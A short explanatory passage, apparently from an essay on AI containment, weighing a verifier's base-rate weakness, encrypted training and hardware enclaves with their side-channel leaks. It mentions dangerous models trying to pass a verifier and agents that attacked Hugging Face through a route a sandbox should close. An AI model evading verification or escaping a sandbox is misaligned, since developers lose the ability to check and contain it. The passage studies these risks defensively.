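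A good verifier could still let through many dangerous models if safe ones were rare. Suppose 90% of the models that developers trained in the box were dangerous, and the verifier accepted every safe model and only 1% of the dangerous ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would accept 100 safe ones and 9 dangerous ones, so about 8% of the released models would be dangerous. A dangerous model that was trying to pass could succeed more than 1% of the time, and developers would have trouble noticing, because they would learn only that a rejected model had failed.

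After an encrypted training run, the developer wants to release the model. Once decrypted, it is an ordinary model, and if it works as an agent, it needs the same sandbox as any other. Encrypting the training of the agents that attacked Hugging Face would not have closed the route they used.

The developer could keep the model encrypted while customers use it, but would then incur the overhead on every answer, not just once during training. Customers would also have to decrypt the answers to use them, which brings back the gatekeeper's problem.

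Hardware enclaves, the basis of confidential computing, already have an overhead close to 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, explains that these processors encrypt data whenever it leaves the chip and that a developer could, in principle, use them from training to deployment. They are a practical way to protect a model from theft. But the chip decrypts the data to compute on it, so its heat, timing and radio emissions can still reveal something about what the model is doing, a leak that Christiano's box is meant to prevent.
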